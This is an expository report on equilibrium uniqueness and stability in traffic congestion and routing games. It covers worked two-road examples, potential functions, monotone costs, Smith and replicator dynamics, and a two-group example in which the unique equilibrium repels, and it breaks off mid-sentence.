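# Unique but unstable equilibria: learning and adjustment in congestion and routing games

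## What a congestion game is, and what unique and stable mean

In a congestion game, each player picks from a set of shared resources, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players pick it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced this class of games in 1973. Road traffic is the usual example because drivers choose routes, and a road gets slower as more cars take it. Sending data over the links of a computer network and spreading jobs over a set of servers have the same structure.

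Many of these games have exactly one equilibrium, a state in which no player can lower their own cost by switching. A planner can then forecast how a new bridge will affect traffic by comparing the equilibrium with the bridge to the one without it. The forecast is useful only if drivers actually reach the equilibrium. Horowitz (1984), in *The stability of stochastic equilibrium in a two-link transportation network*, observed that most research and applications assume they do, as long as the equilibrium traffic volumes exist and are unique. He added that researchers had long known this assumption to fail in some models.

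### Thirty cars and two roads

In the graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) give an example in which 30 cars travel from one town to another by either a bypass or a direct road. The bypass takes 50 minutes however many cars use it. The direct road takes 45 minutes plus one minute for every car on it. If nobody took the direct road, it would be five minutes faster than the bypass, so some drivers would switch to it, and each would add a minute to its travel time. With 25 cars on the bypass and five on the direct road, both routes take 50 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

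This state is a user equilibrium, meaning that every route in use takes the same time and no unused route is faster. The British road researcher John Wardrop stated the condition in 1952, so many authors call such a state a "Wardrop equilibrium". It is the only equilibrium here, because the direct road is faster than the bypass when it carries fewer than five cars and slower when it carries more. A route can also be empty at equilibrium. If only four drivers made the trip, all of them would take the direct road, which would take 49 minutes.

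The calculation treats traffic as a fluid, so adding or removing one driver doesn't change anybody's travel time. Theorists call such a game nonatomic. An atomic game has finitely many players, each of whom affects the costs, and this changes the answer slightly. With thirty whole cars, 26 on the bypass and four on the direct road is also an equilibrium. The direct road takes 49 minutes, but a bypass driver who moved there would bring it to 50 and gain nothing. The atomic version therefore has two equilibrium splits, while the nonatomic version has one. In *Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) already assumed that each road user is too small to affect traffic, and noted large trucking firms and the armed forces as exceptions.

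### Link flows and route flows

A link is a single stretch of road, and a route is a chain of links. On two separate roads, "the equilibrium is unique" has one meaning. In a larger network, where routes overlap, it could refer to link flows or route flows. The standard theorem, which Boyles and colleagues prove, is about link flows. If the travel time on each link depends only on the flow on that link and rises with it, then exactly one pattern of link flows is a user equilibrium. The proof uses Beckmann's potential function, which depends on the link flows and is lowest at equilibrium.

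The theorem does not extend to routes, as another of the textbook's examples makes plain. Sixty drivers go from A to C by way of B, with two parallel links from A to B and two more from B to C. At equilibrium each link from A to B carries 30 cars, and the links from B to C carry 40 and 20. Four routes are available, and the drivers can divide among them in different ways that produce those same link flows:

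| Route (A to B, then B to C) | One equilibrium | Another equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| upper link, then upper link | 20 | 30 |
| upper link, then lower link | 10 | 0 |
| lower link, then upper link | 20 | 10 |
| lower link, then lower link | 10 | 20 |

Any mixture of the two columns works as well, so there are infinitely many route-flow equilibria. Large networks have many cases like this. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, cites practical networks with more than ten thousand nodes and links, and a billion routes in use. The non-uniqueness matters when planners need to know who is on a road as well as how many. For instance, a cold engine pollutes more than a warm one, so a forecast of emissions on a link depends on how far its cars have already come.

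Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009) point out in *Balancing Traffic in Networks* that earlier work on learning in networks widely assumed a unique equilibrium whenever delays rise strictly with traffic. For route flows, this is true only if the routes are independent of one another, as they are when no two share a link. Otherwise the equilibria form a convex set, whose dimension grows with the amount of overlap between routes. In the sixty-driver network, this set is a line segment. The route that takes the upper link and then the lower one can carry anything from 0 to 20 cars, and its load determines the loads on the other three routes.

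### Adjustment rules

Theorists need an adjustment rule to predict where drivers go from any state other than the equilibrium. The rule determines tomorrow's choices and costs from today's. Transport researchers also use the term day-to-day dynamics for this kind of adjustment. Most of the rules they study are myopic, meaning that users react to the costs they have just experienced and do not try to predict how others will react. *Modelling road traffic assignment as a day-to-day dynamic, deterministic process* (Cantarella and Watling, 2016) quotes a minimal version that Michael Smith stated in 1979, in which a driver may use the same route tomorrow but can switch only to a route that had a lower cost today.

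That leaves open how many drivers change, and how fast. Under Smith dynamics, drivers move between two options at a rate proportional to the cost saving. Under replicator dynamics, which come from evolutionary biology, an option's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. They suit a population in which people copy whoever is doing well, and under them an option nobody uses stays unused.

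Commuters decide once a day, so the natural model has discrete days: one jump per day, which mathematicians write as an iterated map. Many proofs instead use continuous days, with the adjustment as a smooth flow that obeys a differential equation. Cantarella and Watling regard the smooth version as an approximation, convenient because theorems are easier to obtain, and they warn that the two versions can behave quite differently. The connection between them is simple. Suppose that each day traffic moves a fraction α of the way from its present state to some target, where the target itself depends on the present state:

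tomorrow's flow − today's flow = α × (target − today's flow).

The daily steps approximate a smooth path when α is very small, but traffic can overshoot the equilibrium when α is large.

### Stable, globally stable, and merely not diverging

Suppose two of the thirty cars move from the bypass to the direct road for no good reason. The direct road now takes 52 minutes and the bypass takes 50, so drivers on the direct road have an incentive to switch. A small shift like this from equilibrium is called a perturbation, and definitions of stability differ in what must happen after it.

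An equilibrium is stable if states that start near it stay near it and converge to it, as a marble nudged from the bottom of a bowl rolls back. It is globally stable if states converge to it from every starting state the rule allows. If nearby states stay near an equilibrium without converging to it, the equilibrium is like a marble on a level table, which stays where it is pushed. An equilibrium is unstable if nearby states can move away from it, like a marble balanced on top of a ball.

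Not all authors use the words this way. Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo (2019), in *Stochastic stability of dynamic user equilibrium in unidirectional networks*, call an equilibrium "stable" if the state stays arbitrarily close to it and "convergent" if the state approaches it in the long run. An equilibrium with both properties, like the marble in the bowl, is asymptotically stable. Horowitz uses a stricter definition, in which an equilibrium is stable only if it is unique and traffic converges to it from any start. In this report, "stable" without a qualifier means asymptotically stable.

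In the sixty-driver network, a few drivers can trade routes in a way that leaves every link flow unchanged. All four routes still take the same time, so nobody has a reason to switch back. The equilibrium route flows therefore form a segment, and no single point on it can be asymptotically stable, even if the link flows recover from every disturbance. The route flows need not drift along the segment forever, though. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that under replicator dynamics in continuous time, almost every starting state leads to a particular equilibrium, not just to the set of equilibria.

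Stability has been a concern since the beginning of the mathematical theory of network equilibrium. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955; published as a book in 1956), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, argued that an unstable equilibrium would hardly ever be seen, because nothing would bring traffic back to it after a small deviation. They distinguished stability "in the small", after slight deviations, from stability "in the large", from any initial position. They also conceded that how road users adjust was largely unknown and could only be conjectured. Mahmassani (2003), in *Beyond Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, repeated that remark as an argument for experiments. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten also saw a computational use for stability, since a process by which drivers find the equilibrium can serve as an algorithm for computing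 it. Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, give the same two reasons for caring about stability: stable equilibria are more likely to occur in practice, and they are easier to compute by iteration.

### Where uniqueness is enough

In one setting the planner's assumption is simply correct. It has a single population of identical nonatomic users, two routes, and continuous days.

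Let x be the share of users on route 1, and let d(x) be the cost of route 2 minus the cost of route 1 at share x. Positive d means that route 1 has the lower cost. Assume that d is continuous and that the game has a single equilibrium x\*, strictly between 0 and 1.

At x = 0 everybody is on route 2. This is not an equilibrium, so route 1 must be cheaper and d(0) is positive. At x = 1 everybody is on route 1, and by the same reasoning d(1) is negative. Any share in between at which the two costs are equal is an equilibrium, so d is zero only at x\*. Since d is continuous, it cannot change sign without passing through zero, so it is positive everywhere to the left of x\* and negative everywhere to the right.

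Now suppose users adjust by any rule that, on balance, moves them to the cheaper route. The speed dx/dt is then assumed to be a continuous function of x with the same sign as d(x). The share x rises when it is below x\* and falls when it is above. It cannot pass x\*, so it must converge to some limit. The speed is zero at that limit, and it is zero only at x\*, so the equilibrium is globally stable. Replicator dynamics never send users to an empty route, so they are guaranteed to converge only from starts at which both routes have some users. If the equilibrium is a corner, say x\* = 0, then d is negative at every larger x, and the same argument shows that everybody ends up on route 2.

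With the bypass as route 1, the thirty-car example gives d(x) = 25 − 30x, which is zero at x = 5/6, or 25 cars. Suppose drivers follow Smith dynamics, and each day 1% of those on the slower road leave it for each minute they would save. If all thirty begin on the direct road, that road takes 75 minutes, switching saves 25 minutes, and cars leave at a rate of 7.5 a day. When ten remain, the saving is five minutes and the rate is half a car a day. The rate falls toward zero as the number of cars on the direct road approaches five, and that number never drops below five.

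The proof relies only on uniqueness, so it holds even if roads don't get slower with use. Consider two bus lines that each run more often, and so take less of their riders' time, when more people ride. An even split is an equilibrium, but it repels, because once one line is slightly ahead, riders desert the other. Everybody riding the same line is also an equilibrium, whichever line it is. In this setting, an equilibrium that repels is never the only one. *Properties of equilibria in transport problems with complex interactions between users* (Iryo and Watling, 2019) lists economies of scale like these among the cases in which both uniqueness and stability may fail. It contrasts them with ordinary static route choice, where costs that rise strictly with each link's own traffic guarantee both.

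### What a counterexample has to have

The proof requires the state to be a point on a line and to move smoothly. Under these conditions, the state cannot get from one side of x\* to the other without passing through x\*. A unique equilibrium that users fail to reach is possible only if at least one of these conditions fails.

One way to allow instability is to add a dimension. With three routes, or with two groups of users who have different costs and choose between the same two roads, the state is a point in a plane, and it can circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it. Each group may move to its own lower-cost road while the two shares together spiral outward. Memory also adds dimensions, because if drivers choose routes based on remembered travel times, the state must include those memories as well as the traffic. Choice of departure time adds a dimension for every moment at which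 a commuter could leave. Bar-Gera and colleagues proved in April 2026 that a unique equilibrium in a model of that kind is unstable under a broad class of myopic rules. Extra dimensions don't always produce instability, since convergence proofs cover networks with any number of routes where Beckmann's potential function exists.

If the state can jump instead, two roads are enough. Mahmassani illustrates this with all drivers reacting to yesterday's costs. Suppose all thirty cars take the bypass on Monday. The empty direct road would have taken 45 minutes, so on Tuesday all thirty take it, and it takes 75. On Wednesday they are all back on the bypass. Traffic still does not settle if only a fifth of the drivers on the slower road switch each day. From the same start, the direct road carries 0, 6, 4.8, 9.8, 7.9, 6.3, 5.0, 4.0 and then 9.2 cars, and the sequence approaches a cycle that repeats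 every nine days. This happens because the fraction who switch does not shrink with the incentive. When the direct road is only a few seconds faster than the bypass, about five drivers still move to it.

Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics*, quote Beckmann and his co-authors as saying that equilibrium means only a constant average of delays over time, around which traffic may vary. In the nine-day cycle, however, even the average differs from the equilibrium. The direct road carries 6.7 cars on average over a full cycle, compared with five at equilibrium, so a planner who waited for the fluctuations to average out would still have the wrong forecast. Other jump rules on two roads produce chaos. According to Mahmassani, Beckmann and his co-authors made more useful suggestions about the adjustment itself: the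 fraction of drivers who switch might fall as the gap between the routes narrows, and drivers who have already been through oscillations might give some weight to older experience.

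## When convergence can be proved: potential functions and monotone costs

Researchers have two main ways of proving that users who keep adjusting will reach equilibrium. One is to find a potential function, a single function of the traffic that falls with every selfish switch. The other is to show that the costs satisfy a condition called monotonicity, which also holds in some networks that have no potential function.

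### Beckmann's potential

Write xₐ for the traffic on link a and cₐ(xₐ) for its travel time. Beckmann's potential function adds up the areas under the travel-time curves of all the links:

B = Σₐ ∫ cₐ(z) dz, with each integral running from 0 to xₐ.

Take the thirty cars again, with y of them on the direct road. The bypass contributes 50(30 − y) and the direct road contributes 45y + y²/2, so

B = 1500 − 5y + y²/2.

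B is 1500 when the direct road is empty and 1800 when all thirty cars are on it. Its lowest value, 1487.5, is at y = 5, the user equilibrium. B differs from the total time that drivers spend on the road, which is 1500 − 5y + y² and is lowest at y = 2.5.

The minimum of B is a user equilibrium in any network where each link's travel time depends only on its own traffic. Suppose a small amount of traffic ε moves from route r to route s, whose travel times are Cᵣ and Cₛ. Links that belong to both routes carry the same traffic as before. On the other links of r, B falls by ε times their travel time, and on the other links of s it rises by ε times theirs. To a first approximation,

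change in B = ε × (Cₛ − Cᵣ).

If drivers are using r while s is faster, this move lowers B, so B was not at its minimum. At a minimum, therefore, no route in use is slower than an alternative, which is the definition of a user equilibrium. If travel times do not fall as traffic grows, B is convex and every user equilibrium minimizes it. If travel times strictly increase with traffic, only one pattern of link flows minimizes B.

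The same formula implies that drivers who switch to a faster route lower B by the time they save. Rosenthal used an analogous function for games with finitely many players.

### Rules that lower the potential

If the traffic Xᵣ on each route changes at the rate dXᵣ/dt, the potential changes at the rate

dB/dt = Σᵣ Cᵣ dXᵣ/dt.

Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, which appeared in a journal in 2001, used this identity to prove convergence for a broad class of adjustment rules at once. The class has two main conditions. Positive correlation requires the sum on the right to be negative whenever traffic is moving. Some drivers may switch to slower routes, as long as traffic on balance moves toward faster ones. Noncomplacency requires that traffic come to rest only at an equilibrium. (Sandholm also assumes that the rule is continuous in a technical sense and that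 it keeps the number of travellers fixed.)

Positive correlation makes B fall as long as traffic moves. Because B cannot fall forever, traffic approaches states of rest, which are equilibria by noncomplacency. This holds from every starting state, which excludes cycles and chaos. Sandholm concludes that a congestion game with strictly rising costs has a unique, globally stable equilibrium. Where routes overlap, only the link flows are unique.

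Smith dynamics meet both conditions. Replicator dynamics violate noncomplacency, because under them drivers never switch to an empty route, even a faster one. The theorem therefore guarantees only that replicator dynamics converge to states of rest.

Every game with one population and two options has a potential, the integral of the cost difference between them. This is why the two-route proof in the previous section did not need to assume that roads slow down with use. It also means that having a potential does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. For the two bus lines, the even split is a peak of the potential, and the two states in which everyone rides the same line are valleys. *Potential in population games* (2026) defines a more general potential and links it to every path of individual improvements.

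### When travel times depend on other links

A potential exists only if the effects between links are symmetric. An extra car on link a must delay the drivers on link b by as much as an extra car on b delays the drivers on a. This is trivially true when links do not affect each other, but junctions break it. Drivers waiting to leave a side road lose time to the traffic on the main road, while main-road drivers with priority lose little or nothing to them. Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, gave conditions for all three properties that apply when delays depend on intersecting traffic. The key condition in this line of work is that costs are monotone: for any two flow patterns X and Y,

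Σᵣ (Xᵣ − Yᵣ) × (Cᵣ(X) − Cᵣ(Y)) ≥ 0.

Costs are strictly monotone if the sum is positive whenever X and Y differ. Monotonicity means that when some users switch, the costs of the options they join rise by at least as much as the costs of the options they leave.

Suppose that main-road and side-road drivers make different trips, and that each group also has an alternative route with a fixed travel time. Each main-road car adds one minute to the main road and k minutes to the side road. Each side-road car adds one minute to the side road only. If the main-road traffic changes by u and the side-road traffic by v, the sum in the definition is

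u² + kuv + v².

This is never negative if k is between 0 and 2. A potential exists only if k is zero, but costs are monotone as long as the main road's effect on the side road is at most twice the side road's effect on itself.

Monotonicity is sufficient for convergence here but not necessary. It fails when k = 3, yet main-road drivers still settle as they would on any two routes, because the side road does not affect them. Once main-road traffic stops changing, side-road drivers settle too.

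### Uniqueness in two lines

The uniqueness proof uses another way of writing the equilibrium condition, which Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, connected to an existing branch of mathematics. Imagine freezing all travel times at their equilibrium values. Everybody is already on a fastest route, so no other way of distributing the travellers could have a lower total time. If X is an equilibrium, then for every possible pattern Y,

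Σᵣ Cᵣ(X) × (Yᵣ − Xᵣ) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that X and Y are both equilibria. The inequality also holds with X and Y exchanged, and adding the two versions gives

Σᵣ (Xᵣ − Yᵣ) × (Cᵣ(X) − Cᵣ(Y)) ≤ 0.

Strict monotonicity makes this sum positive unless X = Y, so there is only one equilibrium. The same proof works with links in place of routes. In the sixty-driver network, the different equilibrium route flows all produce the same travel times, so the sum is zero for any two of them. Route costs there cannot be strictly monotone, although link costs can.

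### Smith's proof of stability

Under Smith dynamics, drivers on route r move to a faster route s at the rate Xᵣ(Cᵣ − Cₛ). Let [z]₊ stand for z when z is positive and for zero otherwise. Summing over the routes s that serve the same trip gives

dXᵣ/dt = Σₛ Xₛ[Cₛ − Cᵣ]₊ − Σₛ Xᵣ[Cᵣ − Cₛ]₊.

Smith (1984), in *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*, proved that if costs are monotone and links have no explicit capacity limits, every path of this system converges to the set of user equilibria. The proof needs a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from equilibrium that falls along every path. One year earlier, Smith (1983), in *The existence and calculation of traffic equilibria*, had already given a measure of departure from equilibrium and an algorithm that reduces it to zero. For the 1984 dynamics, the function is, up to a constant factor,

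V = Σᵣ XᵣSᵣ, where Sᵣ = ½ Σₛ [Cᵣ − Cₛ]₊².

Sᵣ is half the sum of the squared savings available to a driver on route r. V is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria, where nobody can save time by switching. In the thirty-car example, with y cars on the direct road, V is ½y(y − 5)² when that road is the slower one. It falls from 9,375 with all thirty cars on the direct road to 125 with ten.

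V changes because drivers move and because costs change. The movement of drivers contributes Σᵣ Sᵣ dXᵣ/dt. Every switch is to a faster route, and a faster route has a smaller S, so this sum is negative as long as anybody is switching. The changes in costs contribute

Σᵣ Σₛ Xᵣ[Cᵣ − Cₛ]₊ × (dCᵣ/dt − dCₛ/dt).

The factor Xᵣ[Cᵣ − Cₛ]₊ is the rate at which drivers move from r to s. Collecting terms, each dCᵣ/dt is multiplied by the traffic leaving route r minus the traffic joining it, which is −dXᵣ/dt. Altogether,

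dV/dt = Σᵣ Sᵣ dXᵣ/dt − Σᵣ (dCᵣ/dt)(dXᵣ/dt).

The proof uses monotonicity only in the last sum. Monotonicity means that, over a short interval, the products of flow changes and cost changes cannot sum to less than zero, so subtracting them cannot raise V. Without monotonicity, the last term can be positive and outweigh the first.

In *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium* (2016), Smith and Watling adapted the route-swapping rule and its Lyapunov function to drivers who misjudge travel times. Their system comes to rest at a stochastic user equilibrium, in which each driver takes the route that seems fastest.

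### Uniqueness and stability are separate conclusions

Uniqueness and stability both follow from the same hypothesis about costs, but neither implies the other. The uniqueness proof compares two equilibria and does not involve an adjustment rule. The stability proof compares the state of traffic with its state a moment later, and it works even if there is a segment of equilibria. The equilibria of the bus lines are stable but not unique.

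Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, observe that most of the games theorists use to illustrate non-convergence have a unique equilibrium. One example is rock-paper-scissors in a large population, where a loss subtracts more than a win adds, so the payoffs are not monotone. At the only equilibrium, a third of the players choose each option. Under replicator dynamics, any small departure from equal shares grows as the shares spiral outward.

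### Which rules converge under monotone costs

Hofbauer and Sandholm call a game with monotone costs a "stable game", though not every reasonable adjustment rule leads to equilibrium in such a game. Positive correlation is enough for convergence when there is a potential, but they constructed a rule that satisfies it and still cycles in a stable game.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes. Users switch only to options that do better than average, but they mostly avoid an option if the one it beats is doing well. From many starting states, the shares of users choosing each option enter a limit cycle, a closed loop that they repeat.

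This can happen because positive correlation allows any movement within 90 degrees of the direction of the payoffs. In a stable game, moving exactly in that direction never takes the population further from equilibrium, but some of the other allowed movements do. Hofbauer and Sandholm rule out persistent outward movement with a condition they call integrability, under which the switching rates are the slopes of a single function. It holds, for example, if the rate of switching to an option depends only on that option's own advantage over the average. For rules that compare options in pairs, they instead require that the rate at which users take up a better option depend only on the size of the saving and the option they switch to. Smith dynamics satisfy this condition.

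They list convergence results for six standard rules:

| Rule | How users adjust | Result under monotone costs |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | move between two options at a rate proportional to the saving | convergence to the set of equilibria |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | move to options better than average, at a rate proportional to the advantage | convergence to the set of equilibria |
| Best response | reconsider at a constant rate and pick the best option | convergence to the set of equilibria |
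| Logit | reconsider at a constant rate and pick better options with higher probability | convergence to a single state, generally not the exact user equilibrium |
| Replicator | an option's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average | may circle the equilibrium; converges if costs are strictly monotone and all options start in use |
| Projection | shares move toward lower costs as directly as the limits on shares allow | may circle the equilibrium; converges if costs are strictly monotone |

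Strict monotonicity therefore adds convergence for the replicator and projection rules, as well as uniqueness. Under Smith dynamics, it guarantees convergence to a point rather than only to a set. It also makes the results more robust. A potential requires the effects between links to be exactly symmetric, so a slight change in one link's delays can destroy it. Strict monotonicity is an inequality that can still hold after small changes, and Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that games close to a strictly stable game are also strictly stable.

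### Queues that change over the day

So far each road has had one travel time per day, but in rush-hour traffic the delay depends on when a driver arrives at the queue. Mounce's *Existence, uniqueness and stability of equilibrium in dynamic traffic networks* fixes each driver's departure time and lets only the route change. Cars queue at the end of a link when they arrive faster than its capacity, and leave in order of arrival. The flow on a route is a function of the time of day. Drivers compare today's travel times for their own departure time and swap routes by Smith's rule.

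The definition of monotone costs and Smith's Lyapunov function carry over if the sum over routes is also integrated over the day. Mounce uses both to prove global convergence, but costs are monotone only if each route passes through at most one congested bottleneck and no bottleneck's capacity falls during the day.

The condition on capacity can be explained by comparing two flow patterns at a bottleneck that has a queue all morning. In the first, ten more cars arrive early and ten fewer arrive late than in the second. Early on, the first pattern has more traffic and longer delays, so the contribution to the integral is positive. Later it has less traffic, but its delays are still longer because its queue still holds some of the extra cars, so the contribution is negative. With constant capacity the two contributions cancel exactly, so costs are not strictly monotone even in this favourable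 case. If capacity has fallen in the meantime, the ten cars take longer to clear, the negative contribution is larger, and costs are not monotone.

Mounce extends the result to falling capacities by giving less weight to later times of day. This requires the travel time to a bottleneck to be constant and the same on every route through it, which Mounce considers unlikely in practice. Monotonicity generally fails when a route has several bottlenecks, and in one example network Smith's function is no longer a Lyapunov function. Equilibrium travel times are still unique if all drivers share one origin and one destination. Networks with many origins and destinations may have several separate equilibria, each attracting its own set of starting states. Monotonicity also fails when drivers can choose their departure times.

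Satsukawa and colleagues take a different approach, which allows several bottlenecks per route. They consider individual vehicles in unidirectional networks, which include all networks with a single origin or a single destination. With a single origin, the proof relies on the order of departure. The first driver to leave can take the fastest route, and nobody who leaves later can delay that driver. The same then holds for the second driver, and so on. They extend this ordering to all unidirectional networks and use it to show that, from any assignment of routes, some sequence of switches leads to an equilibrium, with each switch made by one driver who saves time.

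Other sequences of time-saving switches may cycle. But if one randomly chosen driver reconsiders each day, traffic can leave any such cycle and eventually reaches an equilibrium. The network class and Mounce's each include networks that the other does not.

Their stability result applies when drivers also make occasional mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, traffic spends nearly all of its time in states called stochastically stable, at least one of which is an equilibrium. This is weaker than stability in the sense of the marble in the bowl, because mistakes can still move traffic from one equilibrium to another. The result depends on drivers switching only when they strictly save time.

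### A daily rule that divides traffic between equal routes

Apart from this last result, the proofs above treat days as continuous. *On the Convergence of the Method of Successive Averages* extends some of them to daily steps. It shows that when route costs are monotone and smooth, traffic gets close to equilibrium if the step size is fixed and converges to it if the steps shrink suitably over time. Costs in the queueing model are not smooth enough for this proof.

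Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, ask what keeps traffic at its equilibrium split between equally fast routes. If one of two such routes carries twice as much traffic as the other, for example, no driver loses by switching. John Harsanyi described this problem for games in general in 1973. Smith's rule avoids it by assuming that drivers never switch between equally good routes.

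Li and colleagues propose a rule in which drivers add up past costs instead of averaging them. Let sₖ be the accumulated cost of route k. Each day, sₖ grows by η times the route's cost on the previous day, and the share of drivers who choose route k is proportional to exp(−r sₖ). When r is large, drivers respond strongly to differences in accumulated cost. With a constant η, this is the multiplicative weights rule, because each day the weight of a route changes by a factor of exp(−rη × cost).

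In their worked example, three units of traffic choose among three routes that cost x₁, x₂ + 1 and x₃ + 2.25, where each x is the traffic on the route. At equilibrium, route 1 carries two units, route 2 carries one, and both cost 2. Route 3 is empty. With r = 0.25, η = 1 and no initial preferences, traffic divides equally on the first day, and the routes cost 1, 2 and 3.25. On the second day, the shares are 43%, 33% and 24%. As the costs of routes 1 and 2 approach each other, the difference between their accumulated costs settles at ln 2 / 0.25, about 2.8, which gives route 1 twice the traffic of route 2. Route 3's accumulated cost grows by at least 0.25 a day more than the others', so its share shrinks to zero. If drivers averaged past costs instead, routes 1 and 2 would end up with the same average, and the same formula would give them equal shares.

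Li and colleagues prove that this rule reaches a user equilibrium from any finite starting valuations, in networks of any shape. Link costs must be smooth and monotone, and the effects between links must not be too asymmetric. The step η may shrink to zero, but the steps must sum to infinity, or drivers stop learning before they reach equilibrium. η can instead stay constant below 1/(2rL), where L measures how steeply costs respond to the route shares. With this constant step, a statistical distance between the route shares and those of any equilibrium never grows from one day to the next.

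The limit on the constant step matters. In a test network with four routes and η = 1, traffic converged in fewer than thirty days at r = 1 but failed to converge at r = 2.5. An averaging rule can reproduce the accumulation rule exactly if r grows in proportion to the number of days while the weight of new experience shrinks at the same rate. But when Li and colleagues changed the exponents of these rates by 1%, traffic was still far from their target precision after 100,000 days. The theorem also assumes that drivers learn the costs of routes they did not take.

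The same rule determines which of many route-flow equilibria the drivers reach. A route's accumulated cost is the sum of its links' accumulated costs, so its weight is a product with one factor for each link. In the sixty-driver network, drivers who start without preferences therefore choose their second link independently of their first. Half take the upper link from A to B and two thirds take the upper link from B to C, so a third take both. The four routes carry 20, 10, 20 and 10 drivers, which is the first of the two equilibria in the earlier table.

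Initial preferences never quite disappear, because one ratio keeps its starting value: the traffic on the route with both upper links times the traffic on the route with both lower links, divided by the product of the traffic on the other two routes. The link factors cancel in this ratio. Without initial preferences the ratio is 1. If it starts at 5, the drivers end up split 25, 5, 15 and 15 across the four routes, but each link carries the same number of cars as it would without initial preferences.

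## Two groups of users: a unique equilibrium that repels

The convergence proofs so far assume a potential function or monotone costs. A game with neither can still have exactly one equilibrium, and adjustment may then move users away from it. Iryo and Watling built a small example that treats days as continuous and has two groups of users, with two options for each group.

### Three time slots and one queue

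Commuters pass a bottleneck in one of three time slots. Slot 3 is too late for group A, which travels in slot 1 or slot 2 and prefers slot 2. Slot 1 is too early for group B, which travels in slot 2 or slot 3 and prefers slot 3. Each group has one unit of traffic. A commuter delays the others in the same slot, and delays those in every later slot γ times as much, because the queue takes time to clear. The example is a coarse version of Vickrey's bottleneck model, in which commuters can leave at any moment.

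Let x_A be the share of group A in slot 1 and x_B the share of group B in slot 2. The delays in the three slots are

w₁ = x_A

w₂ = γx_A + (1 − x_A) + x_B

w₃ = γ + γx_B + (1 − x_B).

The first γ in w₃ comes from group A, all of which travels before slot 3. Commuters also bear a schedule cost in the slot they like less: 1.75 for group A in slot 1 and 2 for group B in slot 2. Let u_A and u_B be each group's saving from its earlier slot compared with its later one. With γ = 2.5,

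u_A = w₂ − (w₁ + 1.75) = 0.5x_A + x_B − 0.75

u_B = w₃ − (w₂ + 2) = −1.5x_A + 0.5x_B + 0.5.

A group moves toward its earlier slot when its u is positive and toward its later slot when it is negative.

The odd feature is the term 0.5x_A in u_A. For each unit of group A's traffic that moves from slot 2 to slot 1, the delay rises by one unit in slot 1 and by 1.5 units in slot 2, because the queue those commuters leave behind adds more delay to slot 2 than their departure removes. Slot 1 therefore becomes relatively more attractive, so the rest of group A has a stronger reason to follow them. Group B has the same term in its own share.

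### Only one equilibrium

If both groups use both of their slots, u_A and u_B must be zero, and the only solution is x_A = x_B = 0.5. The delays there are 0.5, 2.25 and 4.25. Group A incurs 2.25 in either of its slots, and group B incurs 4.25.

Any other equilibrium would have at least one group entirely in one slot. Suppose first that both groups are:

| Group A | Group B | u_A | u_B | Who gains by moving |
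|---|---|---|---|---|
| slot 2 | slot 3 | −0.75 | 0.5 | group B, to slot 2 |
| slot 2 | slot 2 | 0.25 | 1 | group A, to slot 1 |
| slot 1 | slot 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 | group B, to slot 3 |
| slot 1 | slot 3 | −0.25 | −1 | group A, to slot 2 |

None of these is an equilibrium. If only one group is entirely in one slot, an equilibrium requires the other to be indifferent between its two slots, but it never is. With all of group A in slot 2, u_B is at least 0.5, and with all of it in slot 1, at most −0.5. With all of group B in slot 3, u_A is at most −0.25, and with all of it in slot 2, at least 0.25. The even split is therefore the only equilibrium.

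The moves in the table form a cycle. Group B moves into slot 2 when it is quiet, and the crowding drives group A to slot 1. Group A's queue then spills into slot 2 and drives group B to slot 3, which makes slot 2 attractive to group A again.

### The spiral

Under Smith dynamics, commuters leave the worse slot at a rate proportional to the saving:

dx_A/dt = (1 − x_A)[u_A]₊ − x_A[−u_A]₊,

and likewise for group B. Near the equilibrium about half of each group is in each slot, so both speeds are close to half the saving. If a and b are small displacements of x_A and x_B from 0.5, then approximately

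da/dt = ½(0.5a + b)

db/dt = ½(−1.5a + 0.5b).

The numbers in brackets form the interaction matrix, with rows (0.5, 1) and (−1.5, 0.5). Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is 1. Its determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 × (−1.5) = 1.75. The growth rates of a small perturbation, or eigenvalues, are the solutions r of

r² − (trace) r + (determinant) = 0,

which here are 0.5 ± 1.22i. The imaginary part means that the state circles the equilibrium, and the positive real part means that the circles widen. The factor of ½ halves both. A perturbation therefore grows at a rate of 0.25 a day and goes round once in about ten days, and each turn makes it about thirteen times larger.

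Iryo and Watling simulated Smith dynamics from two starting states, one with both shares at 0.49999 and one with both at 0.9. Both paths approached a limit cycle. At the rate just calculated, the swings on the first path take about forty days to become easy to see.

The cycle stays inside the square of possible states because Smith dynamics pull nearby states together when the savings are large. The area of a small patch of states grows at a rate of 0.5 a day at the equilibrium, but shrinks at the same rate where both shares are 0.9. No state can cross the cycle, so the area inside it stays the same, and growth near the equilibrium must cancel shrinkage further out inside it.

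Replicator dynamics have the same linear form near the equilibrium, with a factor of ¼ instead of ½, so the equilibrium repels under them too. In this example, the state passes near the four extreme states in the table, one after another, coming closer and staying longer each time it returns, and there is no limit cycle inside the square.

### Why the ratio 2 matters

For a general spillover ratio γ, the interaction matrix has rows (γ − 2, 1) and (1 − γ, γ − 2). Its trace is 2(γ − 2) and its determinant is (γ − 2)² + γ − 1. The determinant is positive whenever γ is above 1, so only the trace changes sign, at γ = 2. Small perturbations of an equilibrium at which both groups use both slots die out when γ is below 2 and grow when it is above 2.

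The same number separates monotone costs from costs that are not monotone. If the two shares change by a and b, the sum in the definition of monotone costs is

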